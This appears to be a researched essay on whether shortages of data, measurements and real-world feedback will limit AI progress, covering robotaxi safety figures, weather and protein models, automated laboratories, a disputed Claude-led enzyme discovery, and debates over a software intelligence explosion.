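The first row comes from Waymo's own data, reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* explains that Waymo applies a 32% correction to the human figure because drivers don't report every minor injury. Without that correction, the human rate would still be nearly four times Waymo's. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, produced the second row independently, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the institute found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron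 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may reflect automatic emergency braking.

The third row divides the 797 crashes that Infobae reports by roughly 100 million miles, an estimate based on Waymo's (2026) figure of over 4 million miles a week. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) is the source for the last row and counts nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, all with a safety monitor in the car. Nine crashes are too few for a precise rate, but they give no sign that Tesla's far larger dataset had made its robotaxis safer than Waymo's.

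In July 2026 Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the human rate in the first row, an average driver would have 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and a 24% chance of having none, so the claim is weak evidence of safety even if "notable" means an injury. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists eight crashes in the first two months of service for the Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel. It's hard to turn this into a rate because the 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced in December combine the Cybercab with another model. Kothari also says it is unclear whether that total includes supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

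One clear advantage of a large fleet is that it encounters rare events more often. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. At that rate, Tesla's 29 million miles a day would include over a hundred situations in which an average driver would have hurt someone, compared with about two a day for Waymo. The true number for Tesla is probably lower, because many of its miles are on highways. Waymo can partly compensate for having fewer miles by simulating rare events.

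The two companies also differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of cameras versus lidar, or of data quantity versus quality. Tesla wants a cheap system that works almost anywhere, while Waymo operates in about 15 cities that it has mapped. Tesla's data could still prove useful if its system spreads to new places faster. But Waymo got there first with a fraction of Tesla's 10 billion miles, so mileage is a poor guide to how close a developer is to driverless service.

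### Weather

Weather forecasters have a different problem, because they need to know the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment and nobody can measure all of it. Stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites each observe a part, at different times and with different errors. Forecasting centers merge these observations by a method called data assimilation. A physics model first predicts what each instrument should read, and the program then corrects the model toward the actual readings. For a single temperature, the correction is

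new estimate = f + K(y − f), where K = s_f²/(s_f² + s_y²)

Here f is the model's prediction, y is the reading, and s_f and s_y are their typical errors. If the model predicts 10 degrees with an error of 2, and a thermometer reads 13 with an error of 1, K is 0.8 and the new estimate is 12.4 degrees. A real system does this for millions of linked values at once, so a pressure reading in one place can correct the wind estimate nearby.

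Running one modern version of this program over decades of old observations produces a consistent record called a reanalysis. The best known is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which covers the globe hour by hour back to 1940. The number of observations it uses rose from about 0.75 million a day in 1979 to about 24 million in 2018. Governments paid for nearly all the satellites and stations, and anyone can download ERA5 for free.

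Google DeepMind trained its forecasting model GraphCast on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, each with about 235 million numbers, and predicts the next one. It then feeds its predictions back in to predict further ahead, producing a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. When DeepMind published it in 2023, it was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics model on 90% of 1,380 measures. ECMWF began running its own AI model alongside the physics model in 2025.

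At four states a day, 39 years of weather data contain only about 57,000 states. A developer who wants more can't obtain another 39 years of weather, and each new year adds only 1,460 states. GraphCast also learned partly from physics, because the physics model filled in the places that no instrument had observed. Even a well-trained model still needs current observations to make today's forecast.

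### Proteins and cells

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Laboratories can measure the shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, and since 1971 they have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. According to Kourabi and Patel, 170,000 samples were available to train DeepMind's AlphaFold. A common estimate is that determining a structure again would cost about $100,000, so the samples represent about $17 billion of work, most of it publicly funded.

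AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratories measure them, also relied on DNA sequencing data. Sequencing had revealed the amino-acid chains of enormous numbers of related proteins in different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together are therefore probably close to each other in the folded protein, even when nobody has measured its shape.

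Synthetic data also helped. DeepMind used an early version of the model to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, kept the predictions with high confidence scores, and drew three quarters of the final model's training examples from them. But the early version had learned from measured structures, and the later public database of over 200 million predictions also depends on those measurements. The database holds more than a thousand predictions for each measured structure.

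Models of whole cells have no equivalent archive. A protein often has one main shape, but a cell's behavior depends on its type, its surroundings and its history. The usual way to read which genes are active in a single cell destroys it, so researchers have to compare groups of similar cells instead of measuring the same cell before and after giving it a drug. There are also far too many possible experiments to run them all. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so switching off every possible pair would take about 200 million experiments for one cell type at one moment.

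Tahoe-100M, a public collection released in 2025, has data on 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines under about 1,100 drug treatments. It covers only a small share of the possible conditions, and none of the lines is healthy tissue. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders reported the same year that several large models trained on single-cell data predicted the effects of changing genes no better than very simple formulas. More varied experiments might fix this, but the problem could also be the models themselves.

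### Laboratories in which a model chooses the experiments

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software decides which experiment to run next. A developer can use the results to answer a scientific question or to grade a model during reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel describe how the startup Periodic Labs plans to do this for materials. A model proposes ideas and tests them in increasingly accurate simulators, and only the ideas that pass go on to physical experiments. This saves money, but an error in an early simulator can eliminate a good idea.

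Periodic wants its own measurements partly because published results often contradict each other. A paper may leave out the humidity in the room or the supplier of a chemical. A laboratory that runs its own experiments can record these details, as well as the failures that scientists seldom publish. Another startup, Medra, plans a biology laboratory with hundreds of robots and intends to sell the data to AI developers instead of designing drugs itself. Google DeepMind also planned to open an automated materials laboratory in 2026. Investors and AI companies, rather than governments, fund these laboratories, so competitors may never see the results.

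In December 2025 OpenAI reported a test with the startup Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 tried to improve a standard method for copying DNA. The model alone chose what to try and revised its plan after seeing the results, while people did most of the bench work. The best version produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds the model designed about 36,000 reactions, and the cost of making the test protein fell by 40%.

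These results show that a model trained mainly on text and digital tasks can choose useful experiments. They also show what it could not do from text alone, since GPT-5 needed thousands of measurements to find out which mixtures worked. Both tasks suited the method well, because each reaction was small, gave a number as its result and could run alongside many others. An experiment on aging mice would offer none of these advantages. (How far slow experiments would hold back AI-driven growth is a separate question.)

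### The enzyme dispute of September 2026

Some discoveries need no new measurements at first, because scientists have collected far more data than they have examined. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system, which Anthropic called ART, includes a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) next to a repeating pattern of DNA. Some of its features resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defense that scientists adapted for editing genes.

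Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's scientists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, and 950 AI agents searched for 21 hours. The agents picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, and one agent noticed the repeating pattern. Anthropic says this kind of analysis could take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

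Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the same system for four years without publishing. He had used Claude throughout his work and had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a paper on the enzymes, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He fears that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its biology team cannot see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that the company used his work.

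Even if Anthropic is right about all of this, the finding depended on a lot of earlier work by other people, who had gathered samples from the ocean, soil and other habitats and sequenced the DNA in them. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the reverse transcriptase. The analysis also used data from a 2022 laboratory experiment. Anthropic says the AI found these data on its own, and Mestre says his group had analyzed them too. If Mestre's suspicion is correct, the agents also had some help with the interpretation, and the case is much weaker evidence of independent reasoning.

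Nobody yet knows what ART does. Anthropic has not shown that ART can edit genes, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary. Claude found the pattern by searching database records, but finding out what it does will take experiments. The same databases hold billions of gene sequences, and scientists know the functions of only a fraction of those genes, so better reasoning could still produce many more leads without new samples.

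### Knowledge of a field and general ability

A lack of measurements can limit what an AI system discovers in a particular field without limiting how well it reasons in general. Similarly, a biologist who loses access to a laboratory does not become less intelligent, but she may never find out what ART does. Discovery in mathematics, where models have advanced very quickly, needs no measurements.

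GraphCast and AlphaFold learned from some of the best scientific measurements ever collected, and each became excellent at one task, but neither can draft a contract or fix a computer program. GPT-5 had far broader abilities before anyone connected it to a laboratory. The experiments then gave it data on which reactions worked.

Periodic's approach could also improve a model's general ability. A model whose hypotheses repeatedly fail in physical tests might become better at judging evidence in every field. Nobody has yet shown this transfer. A developer could look for it by training one copy of a model on real laboratory results and another on simulated ones, then testing both in a science that neither was trained on.

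How much new measurement general AI requires also depends on how it is defined. If a system must make discoveries in every science to count, it will need a great deal of new measurement, because neither an AI system nor a human scientist could do that by reasoning alone. A system that only has to do the work of a capable professional needs to decide what to measure and understand the results, but people, satellites or existing instruments can do the measuring.

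## Whether data shortages would slow AI that improves AI

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so an AI system could do them without a robot or a laboratory. Some researchers therefore expect a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research, find better training methods, and use them to build AI systems that are better at research. If those methods also needed much less data, many of today's shortages would be temporary.

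In September 2026, the research organization Forethought published *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, which examines whether data shortages would prevent a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI software improves faster and faster while the supply of computing power stays roughly constant. Forethought concludes that the shortages would slow the early stages but would not stop the acceleration.

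### Where the loop starts

In Forethought's account, the loop starts when a company's AI systems, working alone, would make as much research progress as its human researchers would without any AI developed after 2020. Because people and AI are good at different things, the two together might do ten times as much research work as the people alone. If research work accounts for half of software progress and computing power for the other half, software would improve about three times (√10) as fast. Forethought calls these numbers very rough.

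It also concedes that data shortages might significantly delay this starting point. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but little data showing how good researchers decide which experiments to run. If models keep generalizing poorly from reinforcement learning, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job. The rest of Forethought's argument applies only after someone has solved this problem.

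### Examples of every job

Today's methods might need millions of recorded examples of each job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought replies that by then, AI researchers would have produced a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, so nobody would have to use today's methods.

Forethought distinguishes a trained model from the algorithm that trained it, and a learning algorithm that AI systems developed on digital tasks could also work on other tasks. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the same learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robot control. Humans' ability to learn evolved on the savanna, yet people can use it to learn string theory.

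The distinction is sound, but these examples support only part of the conclusion. AlphaZero played tens of millions of practice games against itself, and transformers need enormous amounts of data in every field where they work. Only the human example combines wide transfer with learning from little data. Forethought proposes a sensible test of developing a method on coding and math, then seeing whether it also speeds up learning of computer games, accounting software and a few real-world tasks.

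Forethought calculates that, with such an algorithm, 1,000 people in each occupation could produce about 300 years of recorded experience per occupation in four months by recording their screens and wearing cameras. It worries more that companies would refuse to share what makes them competitive. In exchange for the data, an AI developer could pay a company more than its expected profits, or train a model that only that company may use.

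Bargaining could still fail, as Forethought shows with an imaginary sandwich industry. Three companies supply bread, butter and cheese, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI developer, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, and the company that held out can claim $4 of that because nobody else has what it has. An equal split of the $9 gives each company only $3, so each would rather be the one that holds out. Forethought still guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion, since companies could not hold out for long once a rival had adopted AI.

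### Growth in training data

Another objection is that AI progress has depended on exponential growth in training data, which cannot continue. Forethought answers that forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate improvements in efficiency, which allow AI to reach the same abilities with less computing power and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment.

They can, but the first half of the answer does not distinguish efficiency in computing power from efficiency in data. Most estimates of software progress measure savings in computing power, and some methods, such as sparse models, achieve those savings by using more data. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved.

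Forethought makes another large concession. Some improvements pay off only in bigger training runs, and a software explosion by definition has little extra computing power. Forethought says that if past progress would have been half as fast with constant training compute, this could very plausibly prevent the explosion. It fairly classes this as a compute problem, not a data problem, but the loop of AI improving AI would stop either way. A researcher who co-wrote *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* says in a comment on an essay by Beren Millidge that scale seems necessary for much of the measured gain.

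### Training data better than experts can make

Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human skill. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Once AI surpasses the best experts, nobody will be able to supply demonstrations better than the AI's own work.

Forethought expects data shortages to slow progress but not stop it, because people and models can often check an answer that they could not have found. A comment on *Slowdown After 2028* describes how a developer might exploit this repeatedly. Suppose a model can solve a hard problem in one of 100 attempts. Reinforcement learning trains it to solve such problems on most first attempts, and it then writes training data that brings a new model to the same level. The new model should solve still harder problems in its best attempt out of 100, and the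 developer can repeat the process. The commenter thinks this is plausible for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result, but warns that it might stall and that other sciences would need physical experiments.

Early evidence was mixed. Nesov cites an experiment by Yue and colleagues in which reinforcement learning improved models' results when they had only a few attempts per problem. With more attempts, the models without this training overtook those with it, at between 8 and 400 attempts depending on the test. This suggests that the training made the models favor solutions they could already find and lose some of the others. These were modest training runs from early 2025, and models have since gone from about 5% to over 97% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. Developers changed more than reinforcement learning in that time, so it is unclear which method produced the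 improvement, but it makes a low limit on what the whole process can achieve hard to believe.

### New methods without textbooks

Forethought's most original objection seems to be what it calls the paradigm tax. Models know today's training methods from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs written by people. When an AI system invents a successor to the transformer, no such material will exist for it. A few AI-written papers would not fill the gap, because models learn poorly from a handful of examples. AI systems might therefore match human researchers on old methods but fall behind them on methods that AI invented.

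When little text or code exists about a new method, a developer could have AI write a large and varied body of it, or improve training so that models need less. Both take time and computing power. Forethought expects this problem and the lack of superhuman data to be fairly minor, and would be surprised if they made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

### Whether the handicap stays constant

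Forethought argues that these two problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. In its example, AI would go from human level to somewhat above it in four months, and from there to superintelligence in one month. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half, so progress still accelerates.

This works only if the handicap does not grow too quickly. Suppose that without data problems each step takes a fraction q of the time the last one took, and that the slowdown from data problems is multiplied by h from one step to the next. Progress accelerates only if

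q × h < 1

In Forethought's example, q is 1/4, so the slowdown would have to quadruple at each step to cancel the acceleration. If q were 0.8, a 25% increase at each step would be enough. Nobody has measured q or how much the slowdown changes at each step. The slowdown could grow because later methods will resemble human-written ones less than the first new methods do, and because harder tasks need more accurate graders. It could also shrink, since a model that learned well enough from a single paper would no longer need the textbooks.

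Even without a data shortage, acceleration isn't guaranteed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that it also depends on how well researchers can divide the work into parts that run at the same time. If that ability improves too slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

### Whether the replies assume the efficiency they need

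Forethought's replies rely on better sample efficiency at two different times. AI would need it at the end of the explosion to learn every job from a few months of recordings, and would need at least some of it near the beginning to overcome the paradigm tax. Forethought itself expects that AI will still be much worse than people at learning from little data near the beginning.

That isn't circular, because AI systems could match human researchers through speed, knowledge and numbers, and then work on the learning problem. But it assumes that systems with this weakness can fix it. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds this "super implausible", because people have worked on the problem for most of a century and the automated researcher would lack learning abilities that children have. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests that accelerating progress might be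 impossible before AI reaches roughly human sample efficiency, because choosing research well requires keeping up with a changing field.

Patel's objection is weaker than it seems, because a designer need not have the ability it is trying to create. The people who built AlphaZero could not play Go nearly as well as it did. Sample efficiency also suits automated research unusually well, because a researcher can train a small model on a fixed amount of text and measure the result, as Kim and colleagues did with 200 million tokens. The reader's objection is harder to answer. Automated research would also require judging which of thousands of such results will matter in a much larger model, and there are few examples from which to learn that judgment.

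### Evidence on learning from less data

Forethought estimates that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. The comparison between Alibaba's Qwen3 and a 13-year-old gave a similar ratio, about 270,000. Kim and colleagues' largest gain in data efficiency that they actually achieved was 3.75-fold. Closing a 270,000-fold gap would take between nine and ten gains of that size, and their effects would have to multiply in full.

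The ratio exaggerates the problem in some respects. Qwen3 learned far more facts than any teenager knows, and winning entries in the BabyLM competition learned English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. It is hard to say how much the best developers have improved, because outsiders don't know what their models trained on. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described a similar difficulty in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Arvind Narayanan published in April 2025. She had looked for good measurements of learning from few examples, but found it hard to confirm that a model did not already know what it was supposed to be learning. One experiment gave a model a phrasebook for a language missing from its training data, but she was unsatisfied because the model never became fluent.

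Models have improved more visibly at in-context learning, which means learning during use from the instructions, examples and results in their input, without changes to their parameters. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 is one sign, since that test uses unfamiliar games. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how quickly models come to understand unfamiliar code is informal, but it concerns real work.

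Such knowledge normally lasts only as long as it stays in the model's context. Continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from one job to the next, would remove that limit. Forethought thinks continual learning will probably require models that store internal "thoughts" as numbers instead of words. Patel expected developers to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought matching people at it could take another five to ten years.

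AI systems already do some of the data work. They rewrite web pages, install software projects for practice tasks and plant bugs for other models to find. In most of these tasks, a program can check the result or the original text supplies the information. Grading criteria are harder to produce, and Brendan Foody claims that a model cannot reliably write them for its own mistakes. Forethought expects AI to write such criteria by thinking for a long time and studying where it fails. This is plausible for AI research because an AI company can watch the work directly. It is much less clear how AI would do this for a job it has never seen anyone do.

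### What task-by-task training suggests

Patel and Millidge see today's spending on practice tasks as evidence that models lack something basic. Millidge compares it to earlier expert systems, for which programmers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. Experts now supply examples instead of rules, but he thinks the effort shows that models "still lack the critical core of learning". Covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive.

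Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at a dinner with her said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that the biologist's laboratory prepares slides in its own way and will have some other small task next week. A person learns each task on the job, while building a separate training program for each would cost more than it saved.

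A reader of Millidge's essay replies that the way AI companies add skills to their models might work even if the models remain far less efficient than a brain. The companies find valuable skills that their models lack, build training tasks for them and train the next model on those tasks. AI is already automating parts of this process. A company that did this fast enough would act like a single quick learner and could automate most jobs within about a decade. After training on enough different tasks, models might also need fewer examples of each new one.

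The reply shows that AI could automate a broad range of work even without the ability to learn. It does little to address the macrophage example, because a company can only train a model for tasks that it knows about and that recur often enough to repay the cost. Spending on practice tasks is also weaker evidence than Patel suggests, since a developer might teach a model to use Excel before selling it for the same reason that employers prefer applicants who already know Excel.

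### Feedback from the real world

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that improving sample efficiency cannot help with most work because the necessary data do not exist. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating and raising money but few step-by-step records of people doing either. Reed compares training on this advice to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of chess games. Coding is an exception because the text that programmers left behind is the work itself.

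He doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because AI researchers in a data center could not tell whether their simulated tasks resembled the real ones. He says software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. In business, he adds, some information does not exist until customers choose between real products. He also thinks that selecting the best continual-learning method requires testing on a wide range of real problems.

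Reed is right that a system cannot learn customers' wishes before they have any, but neither can a new employee. The employee learns from a few weeks of mistakes, and Forethought expects AI to do the same once it is used outside the data center. Forethought agrees with Reed that this stage needs real data. They disagree about whether digital tasks are varied enough to yield a learning method that then needs only a little such data.

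Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, holds a related view. His essay with Sayash Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. *Lab vs. Life* describes the process they envision as a loop in which researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and institutions adapt. In this loop, researchers can make further progress only with feedback from the later stages. Narayanan puts it this way in slides for the World Bank: "Learning from the internet is over."

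*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that the limits on building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the technology, so an AI system cannot remove them by redesigning itself. This argument does not depend on data running out. The guide predicts gradual effects on society even if abilities keep advancing rapidly. That is compatible with fast progress inside AI companies, though Narayanan told Cotra that he thinks much of the learning has to happen through deployment. People are more willing to let an AI research assistant learn by trial and error than to let a shopping agent do so, because a poor report wastes a few minutes while a wrong purchase costs money.

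Narayanan said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world ability developed purely or mostly in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. MolmoBot partly meets that standard because it learned to move real objects from simulation alone, but the skill is narrow. Cotra thinks AI companies are hoping for much more. In her example, ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of long real-world tasks needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to 10,000. No one has published evidence of transfer on that scale. Cotra would prefer AI to keep needing a lot of data for each job, because she thinks that would be safer.

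### Nesov's slowdown

Developers might also run short of money and text before the loop starts. Nesov estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has been growing 3.55-fold a year, partly because companies keep spending more. On that trend, a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He thinks spending $770 billion will probably be impossible unless AI has become much more useful by then. If spending stopped growing, computing power would grow only about 1.4-fold a year, as its price fell. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050, or 2045 if AI companies' budgets still grew slowly.

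Text would run short at about the same time. A sparse model that used the whole 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion tokens. Nesov suggests a developer might approach this by training on 100 trillion tokens fourteen times. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, that would be equivalent to training on about 970 trillion new tokens. Later experiments suggest that very large models tolerate less repetition than this, so Nesov's judgment that it would probably not work that well seems reasonable.

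Nesov presents this as a possibility he can't rule out, and says in the comments that he doesn't particularly expect it. It would happen only if reinforcement learning stopped producing new abilities and no other major advance replaced it. The financial part already looks less likely than it did in 2025, since four American companies planned to invest up to $700 billion in infrastructure in 2026. That sum covers many data centers and customers, not one training system, but it shows that investors will fund far more than Nesov could assume.

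Nesov's forecast and Forethought's are compatible. A software explosion would run on roughly constant computing power, so a slowdown in building data centers would hold back progress much less once the explosion had begun. But if AI were not yet doing most AI research by about 2030, developers would have to get it to that point while computing power and the supply of text both grew more slowly.

### Software and physical work

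AI research can advance without most of the data that other jobs require, because the company doing it can watch the work, run the experiments and check many of the results. These steps take more time and money for physical work. A data center can run thousands of software experiments at once, but a robot that takes an hour to clean a kitchen still takes an hour with a better algorithm.

Better learning methods could still greatly reduce the amount of robot data needed. Patel calls robotics mainly an algorithms problem, because people need very little training to steer existing robots through useful tasks. If a job now takes a million hours of robot recordings to learn, and a new method cuts this a hundredfold, a hundred robots working 20 hours a day could record the necessary 10,000 hours in five days.

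Forethought's plan to film people at work would produce a lot of data even by today's standards. A thousand people working 40 hours a week for four months would record about 690,000 hours, more than Generalist had reported for all tasks combined in April 2026. But video doesn't record force or touch, so even an efficient learner would probably need some practice with the robot's own hands.

Forethought guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries in one year. A company that wanted robots to do the physical work would also have to wait for manufacturers to build them, and for the robots to operate safely for long enough to persuade customers, insurers and regulators.
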